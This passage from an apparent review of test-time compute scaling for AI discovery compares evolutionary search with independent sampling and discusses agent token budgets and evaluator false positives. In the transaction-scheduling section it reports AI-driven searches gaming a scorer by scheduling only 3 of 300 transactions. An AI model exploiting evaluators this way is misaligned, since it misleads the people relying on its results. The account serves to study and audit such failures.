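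SimpleTES more than doubled the speed of a widely used algorithm for LASSO, a statistical method that picks out the variables that matter. It also found rules for laying out quantum circuits that cut the overhead of extra operations by 24.5%, and it improved the best known result on Erdős' minimum overlap problem. Ye and colleagues report that it consistently beat frontier models and more elaborate search systems. These results show that a large search can take a freely available model past the best known results, though they don't by themselves show how much the last thousand evaluations added to the first thousand.

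Ye and colleagues then trained models on the histories of successful searches. The trained models worked more efficiently on familiar problems and, on new problems, found solutions that the original models had missed. Some of the inference budget therefore produced a lasting improvement in the models, whereas TTT-Discover trains a model for a single problem.

The number of evaluations a search needs also depends on how it comes up with ideas. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) modified SimpleTES by restricting what the model sees while it writes proposals and using experience to select among them. Both versions were run with the Kimi-K3 model on five scientific tasks, using four chains for ten rounds, with 40 proposals per round. The modified version finished with a higher score on every task and passed the original's final score after testing fewer proposals.

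*Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (Lin, Lim and colleagues, 2026) varied both the inference budget and the way it was divided. The 49 tasks came from biology and materials science. Each gave the model data generated by a hidden equation, such as how fast a population grows at different times and sizes. The model had to write a program containing an equation and a method for fitting its constants. An evaluator checked how well the program's predictions matched the data, with a tolerance of 10%, and the model could then try again.

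Lin and colleagues tested budgets from 1 to 128 proposals. They define width as the number of proposals the model writes in one round. With a budget of 128, a width of 1 means a chain of 128 revisions, while a width of 128 means independent sampling. Width mattered more than any other choice, and the best width generally rose with the budget:

| Total proposals | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
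|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best width, biology | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Best width, materials | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

At the largest budget, the best biology searches ran four rounds of 32 proposals. This raised accuracy to 98.4%, from 96.5% with 128 revisions made one after another. It also cut the running time from about 127 minutes to 26, because a computer can test all the proposals in a round at once.

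Two rules for choosing which candidates to develop usually gave results within two percentage points of each other. Dividing the population into islands saved a little time but did not reliably improve the equations. This is surprising because many evolutionary systems rely on islands, though searches of 128 proposals may be too short for near-copies to take over the population.

The exact widths in the table are less certain than the trend. Neighbouring widths often did about equally well, and accuracy was close to its ceiling at the larger budgets. Lin and colleagues therefore chose not to fit a general law, and recommend trying a few widths in a small pilot before a long search.

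### Token budgets for agents

A single attempt by an agent can involve hundreds of steps, so researchers usually measure its budget in tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report a large AISI experiment that tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each agent could submit up to 999 answers. When its context (the text a model can take in at once) filled up, the model summarized its earlier work and carried on.

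Every model made ten runs at each task. In five of them it learned whether each submission was correct, and in the other five it got only an acknowledgement. McFadyen and colleagues then measured how much performance improved beyond the budget that other testers typically allow:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
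| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two smallest gains, on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, have different explanations. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times the usual one produced almost no gain. The usual budget on SWE-Bench Pro was already large, and the test less than doubled it. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a wider audience, uses one million tokens as its starting point instead of the usual budget, and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks for a tenfold increase. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain in the table because it comes from only 12 problems and varied greatly between models.

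These scores give an agent credit if any of its submissions was correct, so they are a form of coverage. In practice, someone has to choose an answer, and on HealthBench the models often reached a good one and then replaced it with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the agent was told whether each submission was right, and 9.3 points when it wasn't.

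McFadyen and colleagues also compared putting the budget into one long run (serial) with dividing it among several shorter ones (parallel). Parallel runs helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where the model just answers a question, and least on tasks where the agent gradually changes files or software and has to build on its own work.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues offer an explanation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*. The number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies fairly little between successful runs. If a task takes about 20 million tokens, ten runs of 2 million will probably all fail, while a single run of 20 million has a good chance. This is very different from the coverage formula, in which every fresh attempt has the same chance of success. Across many tasks of different lengths, the success rate still rises smoothly, by about the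 same amount each time the token budget for a single run grows tenfold.

AISI finds that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. They use thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's. The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack, would take an expert about 20 hours, and none of the models AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

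Combining serial and parallel compute can extend the gains to larger budgets. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, a 2026 study of competitive programming, accuracy rose from about 34% with a single answer of 60,000 tokens to about 61% with budgets of up to 7.6 million tokens. That is roughly 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens.

Not every test has found such gains. *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, 2026) evaluated ten leading agents on a broad mix of tasks and found no effective improvement from either longer runs or more parallel ones. Long runs hit the limits of the model's context, and agents with several answers couldn't tell which was right. AISI's setup eased both problems by summarising old work and crediting any correct submission. Hariri et al. (2026) warn against treating such procedures as one "budget", because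 the same number of tokens can support quite different kinds of search.

Newer models also gain more from a larger budget. AISI notes that extra budget rarely helped with cybersecurity tasks until late 2025, because agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. With 2.5 million tokens, a frontier model could complete cybersecurity tasks that take a person about 2 hours, with an 80% success rate. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens extended this to tasks that take about 14 hours. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, and less regularly by using fewer tokens.

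### Discoveries with known budgets

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

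We can't tell from this what ten prompts per problem would have achieved. If every problem had the same 9% chance, ten independent tries would have led to progress on about 62% of them. If the model was certain to make progress on 9% of the problems and had no chance on the rest, ten tries would have added nothing. The actual result would probably be somewhere in between. A single prompt can also start a very long computation, so the number of prompts is a poor guide to the number of tokens.

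OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, took far more work on a single problem. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. This is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 100 years of continuous work by one agent. The agents proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the 88 hours don't include some of the human research behind the result.

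In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found it in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000 in model usage (Anthropic, 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*). By comparison, Yuksekgonul and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars per problem on TTT-Discover.

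Each of these cases gives one budget and one outcome. To draw a scaling curve, researchers would have to run the same model on the same problems with, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, and publish both successes and failures. Even the cost of repeating a discovery is hard to estimate from a single success. If every dollar spent on HAWK had the same chance of producing the attack, success after $100,000 would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an average cost per success from about $27,000 to $4 million.

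The cases suggest that a strong model matters more than a large number of attempts when a problem needs a long chain of correct reasoning. OpenAI's unreleased model made progress on hundreds of research problems with few prompts for each. Pythia solved no programming contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. The Navier–Stokes proof used both a strong model and an enormous number of agents, and no published run shows whether 1,000 agents could have found it.

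A larger inference budget can help weaker models close more of the gap with stronger ones when the evaluator scores partial progress, as it did for SimpleTES and TTT-Discover. A slightly better packing or a slightly faster kernel gives the next round something to build on. Most unfinished proofs have no such score. If a stronger model raises the chance of a complete proof from one in a million to one in a thousand, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success falls from about 3 million to about 3,000. At $10 per attempt, the cost falls from about $30 million to about $30,000.

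## Does guided search beat independent sampling at equal cost?

Guided search, such as evolutionary search or tree search, builds on earlier candidates. Independent sampling generates each candidate from scratch, using a short prompt and little compute. Most studies of evolutionary systems give both methods the same number of candidates, which in practice gives evolution more compute.

### The price of a candidate

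In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of 600 runs by three evolutionary systems on five tasks, 40 for each pairing of system and task. Each run lasted 200 rounds and used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. The systems were OpenEvolve, EvoX (which also evolves its rule for choosing parents) and AdaEvolve (which adapts its search to recent progress).

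Two of the tasks were circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, which is to place a fixed number of points inside a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle. The other three came from computer systems: scheduling work on servers that run language models (PRISM), planning cheap ways to broadcast data (Cloudcast), and scheduling a batch of transactions to finish quickly.

A proposal, meaning one evolved candidate and all the model calls behind it, used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while a fresh sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. On average, a proposal used 5.7 times as many tokens as a sample. Proposals use more because an evolutionary prompt includes the current program and part of the archive, both of which grow during the run. The systems also retry failed replies and make extra calls to steer the search. With 40 million tokens, a system that uses 25,000 per proposal can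 test 1,600 candidates, while sampling at 5,000 tokens each can test 8,000.

The evolutionary systems also differ in how many tokens they use per proposal. On one task, the system that used the most tokens per proposal used 1.9 times as many as the one that used the fewest, so a ranking at equal numbers of proposals partly reflects differences in token use.

### Scores at equal tokens

For the comparison, Oved and colleagues drew 8,000 independent programs per task from the task description alone. They then divided the best score from evolution by the best score from sampling. A ratio above 1 means that evolution did better. The ranges cover the three systems:

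| Task | Ratio at equal candidates | Ratio at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With equal numbers of tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs and by 23% to 28% on the three Heilbronn pairs. Sampling was ahead on the remaining pair, but not significantly.

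Comparing the methods at equal cost rather than at equal numbers of candidates lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07, despite the sixfold difference in price. The extra attempts improved sampling's results little. The last doubling of the number of samples added nothing on circle packing and less than 0.5% on PRISM and transaction scheduling. On four of the five tasks, evolution's lead was already small when both methods had the same number of candidates.

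A 4% difference in score can still be a large difference in quality, especially for someone trying to break a record. Even if evolution had matched the circle-packing record of 2.636 within this budget, a ratio of 1.04 would put the best independent sample at about 2.53, slightly below the 2.541 for a crude five-by-five grid with one extra circle.

### The schedule with 3 transactions

Before the audit, the largest advantage in the study was on transaction scheduling, where AdaEvolve scored 5.06 times as much as sampling. The task has three workloads of 100 transactions each, and the score is

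1,000,000 / (1 + makespan)

where the makespan is the total time the schedule takes. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 transactions with a makespan of 227, for a score of 4,386. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 297. Its makespan was 46 and its score 21,277. The evaluator checked that the schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions in it, but not that every transaction was there.

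Counting tokens did not expose this scorer exploit, because AdaEvolve found it early and with few tokens. Oved and colleagues had to rerun the programs and count the transactions. They went through each run in order, kept the best program that placed all 300, and reran a later candidate only if its score would beat that program's. They therefore reran about six programs per run instead of 200. AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02. OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02, because its best program had left out about 45 transactions.

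Evolution can also spread an exploit, because high-scoring programs become parents. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same trick. But such runs were rare. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, an earlier study by the same group (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the one-transaction schedule. A study with three runs would have had about a 15% chance of including at least one such run.

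### Limits of the token comparison

The sampling pool covered only 28 to 48 million tokens per task, about a fifth of what the evolutionary runs used. By that point sampling had levelled off and evolution was still improving, so Oved and colleagues treat their margins as lower bounds.

The main comparison also used only one model, gpt-5-mini. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution's advantage was again large on Heilbronn (17% to 26%) and small on circle packing (1% to 7%). But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, its advantage averaged 30% on the three computer-systems tasks and was 53% to 59% on Cloudcast. The near-tie on these tasks in the main comparison is therefore partly specific to gpt-5-mini.

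### Feedback without an archive

An evolutionary system adds an archive and feedback from earlier programs to independent sampling. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) keeps the feedback but drops the archive. In each round of the paper's main setting, the model writes 512 edited versions of the best program so far. The highest-scoring version replaces that program if it scores at least as high.

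With gpt-oss-20b, Hill Sampling reached 2.635983085 on circle packing after 14 rounds (7,168 candidates), in under five hours on eight H100 chips. This beat the best earlier published result, 2.635983077, by a margin too small to matter for most purposes. On Erdős' minimum overlap problem, Hill Sampling beat AlphaEvolve's bound but not TTT-Discover's. Repeated edits to the original program did worse on circle packing. On a third task, about sums and differences of sets of integers, all the methods did about equally well.

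Beck and colleagues then tried several additions to the search on the Erdős problem, including showing the model several good programs at once, favouring diverse programs, keeping separate subpopulations and showing the output of each program. None gave a significant advantage. The experiments used only three seeds per method and a different model for each task, and they matched methods by the number of replies, not tokens. Some of the additions, such as showing several programs at once, make prompts longer, so they would probably have compared less favourably at equal tokens.

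Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, did match tokens, and they registered their predictions in advance. Each method had 600,000 tokens per problem on 40 programming-contest problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model. The main results were:

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 96 | 1,426 |
| Evolution with an archive (ShinkaEvolve) | 27 | 1,402 |
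| Short chains of revisions, each from scratch | 54 | 1,560 |
| Short chains, most starting from the best program | 41 | 1,542 |

Revising programs in response to test results raised the score by more than 100 points, while keeping an archive did not improve it, at least at this budget. ShinkaEvolve scored lower than the last method in the table even with twice as many tokens.

Archives could still help in longer searches. A search of 27 programs is barely long enough for an archive to become useful, whereas AlphaEvolve typically tests thousands. ShinkaEvolve was still improving as its budget grew. Xu and colleagues wrote their own version of the system so they could count every token, and their changes may have affected its performance. The advantage of revision over independent sampling was too small to distinguish from chance on a second benchmark and on ten newer contests.

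Their cost figures also show a weakness of using tokens to compare methods. On ten of the problems, 600,000 tokens cost $6.11 with independent sampling and $3.56 with ShinkaEvolve. Companies charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads, and most of the extra tokens in an evolutionary search are ones the model reads. Comparing methods at equal token counts therefore makes search with an archive look more expensive than it is in dollars.

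*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, a code evolution method, with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other simple method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, matched or beat it on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so another run could easily have reversed some of these results.

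How the problem was stated mattered more than the search method. On one inequality, where a smaller bound is better, every method improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. Expert hints in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve matched its best circle packing in all three runs with hints, but in only one of three without them.

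### No harness wins everywhere

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues varied both the number of runs and the number of rounds in each. The ranking of the three evolutionary systems changed with the budget. On Cloudcast, EvoX came last with one run and first with the best of 40. At a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. (With the full budget, the two finished level on PRISM, so the choice may not matter much there.)

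*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 harnesses on circle packing, Heilbronn and an autocorrelation inequality. It used four models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, for 12 model-problem pairs, and generated more than 3.1 million candidates. Within each pair, every harness had the same number of candidates. The baseline always edited the best program so far, much like Hill Sampling, rather than sampling independently.

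The most successful alternative edited a random earlier program 20% of the time and the best program otherwise. Its result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of harnesses tested, which raised the p-value from 0.023 to 0.678. The correction was needed because, with 30 harnesses, at least one is quite likely to do that well by luck. The full OpenEvolve recipe, with its islands and varied archive, ranked lowest.

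Since no harness was reliably best, Gupta and colleagues tried choosing one during the search. Early scores partly predict final ones, so they started 12 runs with different harnesses and cut them to five after 25% of a full run, two after 50% and one after 75%. This used as much computation as five full runs and raised the average score to 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five runs of the baseline. About 87% of the total gain came from the four Heilbronn pairs, although one of them got worse.

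*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) also found that the best balance between many short runs and a few long ones depends on the task, and that moving the budget between runs as results come in works better than a fixed split.

Another option is to let a coding agent decide what to try next. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) compared such an agent with OpenEvolve, running both on the same DeepSeek model. On a scheduling problem, OpenEvolve's solutions were 0.91% away from the reference values and the agent's were 1.08% away. On a more complex routing problem, the agent's solutions were about half as far from the reference values as OpenEvolve's.

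### Memory and test-time training

The strongest evidence for elaborate search comes from problems where the system has to build up a method over many steps. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave independent sampling and OpenEvolve the same budget as TTT-Discover, 25,600 candidates per problem. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later replaced TTT-Discover's weight updates with a written memory. The model periodically writes down ideas that have raised scores and practical advice for producing working code. Later prompts include the general advice and often an idea adapted to the current program.

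These are the results with gpt-oss-120b:

| Method | Erdős overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| TTT-Discover's search without training | 0.380945 | 1.50597 | 0.9537 |
| The same search with training | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
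| The same search with memory | 0.380862 | 1.50275 | 0.9608 |

On both autocorrelation problems, every guided method beat independent sampling, and memory and training each improved on plain search. On the first problem, sampling did not match the best human result of 1.50973. On the Erdős problem, however, sampling beat both OpenEvolve and plain search. OpenEvolve was at a disadvantage because its long prompts filled the model's context and cut off many replies.

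The table compares methods at equal numbers of candidates, but their costs differ because the training and memory rows include extra computation. Liu and colleagues measured the cost of training and memory with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Memory needed 83% to 85% less computation than training and 48% to 58% less running time, not counting the time to evaluate candidates. It also scored better on all five mathematical tasks they tried. The evidence for the saving in computation is stronger than the evidence for better scores, because the score margins are small and the training scores come from earlier papers instead of new runs. Using both methods together gave worse scores than memory alone on the two problems where they tested the combination.

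### Tasks that reward guided search

Evolution had its largest advantage at equal tokens with gpt-5-mini on the Heilbronn problem, and Gupta and colleagues found that tree search also helped most there. In the $20 comparison on the same problem, independent sampling reached 0.0334, ShinkaEvolve 0.0356 and the simple method that reuses earlier programs 0.0365.

Oved and colleagues attribute this to a long path of improvements, along which edits to a good program keep making it better. The geometry makes that plausible. The score is the area of the smallest triangle formed by any three of the ten points. Each point is a corner of 36 of the 120 triangles, so moving it to enlarge the smallest one can shrink another. An edit can build on a program that already handles one such conflict, while a fresh sample has to solve them all again. On PRISM, by contrast, sampling soon finds a program about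 as good as any that evolution produces.

Guided search also has an advantage when working programs are rare, because it can edit a program that already works. With Claude Haiku 4.5, about three-quarters of the independent samples were valid for circle packing, but only a fifth were valid for Heilbronn.

Detailed feedback helps a model repair programs. When Xu and colleagues told the model which tests had failed and why, its next revision fully fixed a partly failing program 52% of the time, compared with 36% when they gave it only the total score and the number of valid cases. The difference in final scores between the two kinds of feedback was too small to be conclusive.

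The cost of testing matters most for AI research. If a test takes a second of computing time, tokens make up most of the cost, so sampling's short prompts reduce the total significantly. Suppose instead that each test is a $5 training run, and that tokens cost $0.05 for a fresh sample and $0.30 for an evolved candidate. The totals are $5.05 and $5.30, so the evolved candidate costs about 5% more.

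*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) compares evolutionary search with independent sampling. GPT-5 proposed changes to the training of a small language model, and testing each idea took a training run on eight GPUs. Both methods began with 80 ideas. Evolutionary search was clearly ahead once each method had tested 160 ideas, and it was still ahead at 240. This was a single comparison with one model. In longer searches, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop improving early, while Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas.

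## Where does sampling more stop paying?

Independent sampling and guided search both have limits that a larger budget can't remove. The evaluator may accept wrong candidates, the candidates may repeat the same few ideas, or the model may almost never produce the idea a problem needs. Testing may also cost more than the answer is worth.

### Wrong candidates that pass

Suppose a share p of a model's candidates is right, and the evaluator accepts all of those plus a share f of the wrong ones. Out of N candidates, it accepts about pN right ones and f(1 − p)N wrong ones. The share of accepted candidates that are right is therefore

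p / (p + f(1 − p))

The share of accepted candidates that are right doesn't depend on N, the number sampled. If 0.1% of candidates are right (p = 0.001) and the evaluator accepts all of those plus 1% of the wrong ones (f = 0.01), a batch of 10,000 yields about 10 right candidates and 100 wrong ones, so only 9% of those accepted are right. A batch of 100,000 yields ten times as many of each, and the share stays at 9%. To raise it to 90%, the evaluator would have to accept no more than one in 9,000 wrong candidates.

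Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out how a search approaches this ceiling. If the system submits a random accepted candidate, its chance of being right is the share above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, where s = p + f(1 − p) is the chance that the evaluator accepts any given candidate. With the same p and f:

| Candidates | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a right candidate exists | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | nearly 100% |
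| Chance that the system submits one | 1.0% | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The evaluator does almost as well as a perfect one when it chooses among ten candidates, but with 10,000 the system usually submits a wrong answer even though the model has almost certainly found a right one. Real data show similar gaps. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated thousands of answers to each problem in a set of competition mathematics problems, at least one answer was right for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43%.

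Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, were the first to state this limit in full. They had language models write short programs, accepted those that passed a benchmark's usual tests, and then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on them. One accepted program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the usual tests contained only whole numbers.

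Weaker models' accepted programs failed the hidden tests more often. For many of these models, the share of accepted programs that were right was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so even unlimited attempts would not let them catch up. Assuming a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even ignoring the compute used. Easy problems are soon solved, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where a wrong program is more likely to be the first to pass.

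In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts found the same pattern when they rechecked mathematics solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. When two attempts were enough to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution, 28% of the accepted ones were false positives, compared with 49% when it took five to eight attempts. Two language models that judged the same solutions reported fewer false positives than the experts did, one about half as many and the other about a quarter as many.

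Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to catch. Iyengar found that the usual programming tests accept 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small older model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Repeated sampling can still reach higher accuracy with the stronger model. If Vicuna were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, about 88% of Vicuna's accepted programs would be right, compared with 97% of GPT-4o's. But the share of one model's wrong programs that the tests accept is a poor guide to the share they will accept from the next model.

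Repeating a weak check doesn't help if it fails in the same way each time. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to 500 mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, so the extra verdicts didn't improve accuracy. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and using nine verdicts raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points. *Verification Trap* (2026) reports a similar problem with tests that models write themselves. When a programming task contained a false premise, increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 barely reduced the number of wrong selections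 among 64 candidates, because the extra tests often missed the same cases.

When a system keeps only the top-scoring candidate, its success as the number of samples grows depends on what share of the very highest-scoring candidates are correct. A single way of exploiting the scorer can reduce that share to zero. In one search, a schedule that left out 297 of 300 transactions scored higher than every valid schedule, and more sampling would only have found it sooner.

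The remedy is a stricter evaluator, even if it rejects some good work. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that on one problem, new tests cut the acceptance rate from about 20% to 3% for wrong programs and from 100% to about 81% for programs previously labelled correct. If 10% of a model's programs are correct, these changes raise the share of accepted programs that are correct from 35% to 75%. The system then has to draw more candidates to replace the good ones it rejects, which it can do with a larger budget.

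How strict a filter should be depends on how many attempts the agent gets. On real software bugs, Iyengar found that filtering an agent's only attempt through a language-model judge lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct fixes. Filtering became worthwhile with two attempts, and with four or more, a stricter threshold worked best.

A proof checker removes the ceiling. It verifies every logical step by computer, so no wrong proof passes, f is zero, and success rises with coverage. People still have to make sure the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask. Most AI research has no equivalent of a proof checker, and more small trials of a training method won't reveal that it fails at scale.

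Imperfect tests can do less damage in training than in a discovery run, because training averages over many tasks, while a discovery run may depend entirely on one accepted candidate. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two benchmarks for training models to program, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. But in the paper's own experiment, a model trained with stricter tests finished only 0.2 percentage points ahead of one trained with leaky tests, a difference well within chance.

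### Attempts that repeat each other

Samples from the same prompt are statistically independent, but a model may put most of its probability on a few ideas, so a thousand samples can all be rewordings of one plan.

*UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough formula for the loss. If ρ is the correlation between the success of one attempt and that of another, k attempts are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 100 attempts count as about 9 and 1,000 as 9.9. No number of attempts counts as more than 10. The formula is crude, and it may undervalue one very unusual candidate in a large batch, but it explains why a curve can flatten long before the budget runs out.

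In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds in 27% of its attempts, averaged over 128 problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solve 61%, about what three attempts would solve if the problems were equally hard. Much of the shortfall comes from 44 problems that the model almost never solves, so more varied attempts could recover only part of it.

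Adding a second model helps less when it fails on the same problems as the first. Gemma-7B mostly fails where Llama does, and mixing the two added 1.6 percentage points. Iyengar calculates that the gain would have been 5 points if their failures were unrelated. Even a large and varied set of systems can fail on the same problems. In a public benchmark of 500 real software issues, 26 were not solved by any of the 175 agent systems that developers had submitted.

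Ideas are harder to compare than right and wrong answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then scored the similarity of each pair on a scale where identical answers get 1. The average similarity was above 0.8 for 79% of model-request combinations, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

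Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score high on similarity even if their ideas differ. In their tests, 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also passed the 0.8 threshold. Shared topic and format explain only part of the effect, because the original study's pairs passed two to three times as often.

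They also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 newer models and sorted them by content. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The next most common image, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4%, and a weaver came fourth with 13.6%. Many other images were rarer. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Neither study collected answers from people, so we don't know whether 750 human writers would have been much more varied.

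In discovery, the one good idea may be among a model's rare outputs. Taking many samples may find it, but changing the prompt to request something different may find it much sooner. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, while adjusting how the model picks its words was less effective. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which is meant to allow more unusual wording, but 61% of response pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8.

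Another remedy is to have the model think in different languages. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) drew up to 200 samples from Qwen3, each with a thinking language picked at random from about 100. The number of distinct answers levelled off much more slowly than with any single language, and the gap was still widening at 200 samples. This may not lead to better discoveries, because a new idea also has to pass the evaluator. Most of the evidence on variety comes from writing and brainstorming, with less from scored search. A lack of variety could explain the flat sampling curves on circle packing, but a model that can't write a better packing program would produce the same curve.

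### Ideas a model almost never produces

Suppose a proof needs four unusual steps and the model has a 1% chance of producing each one. Its chance of producing all four in one attempt is one in 100 million, so a 95% chance of success takes about 300 million attempts. At one cent per attempt, that costs $3 million, and a fifth such step would raise the cost to $300 million. If an evaluator could confirm each step separately, about 1,700 attempts in total would be enough for the four-step proof.

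Training can raise a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts problems with known answers, a checker rewards the correct attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make similar attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models, which had not had this training, overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems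 in one mathematics benchmark than its trained version did.

Training can raise a model's success rate with one attempt while lowering its coverage, the chance that it solves a problem at least once in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises A to 50% but lowers B to zero, because the model no longer tries the approach that solves B. Average success with one attempt rises from 3% to 25%, but average coverage with 256 attempts falls from 96% to 50%.

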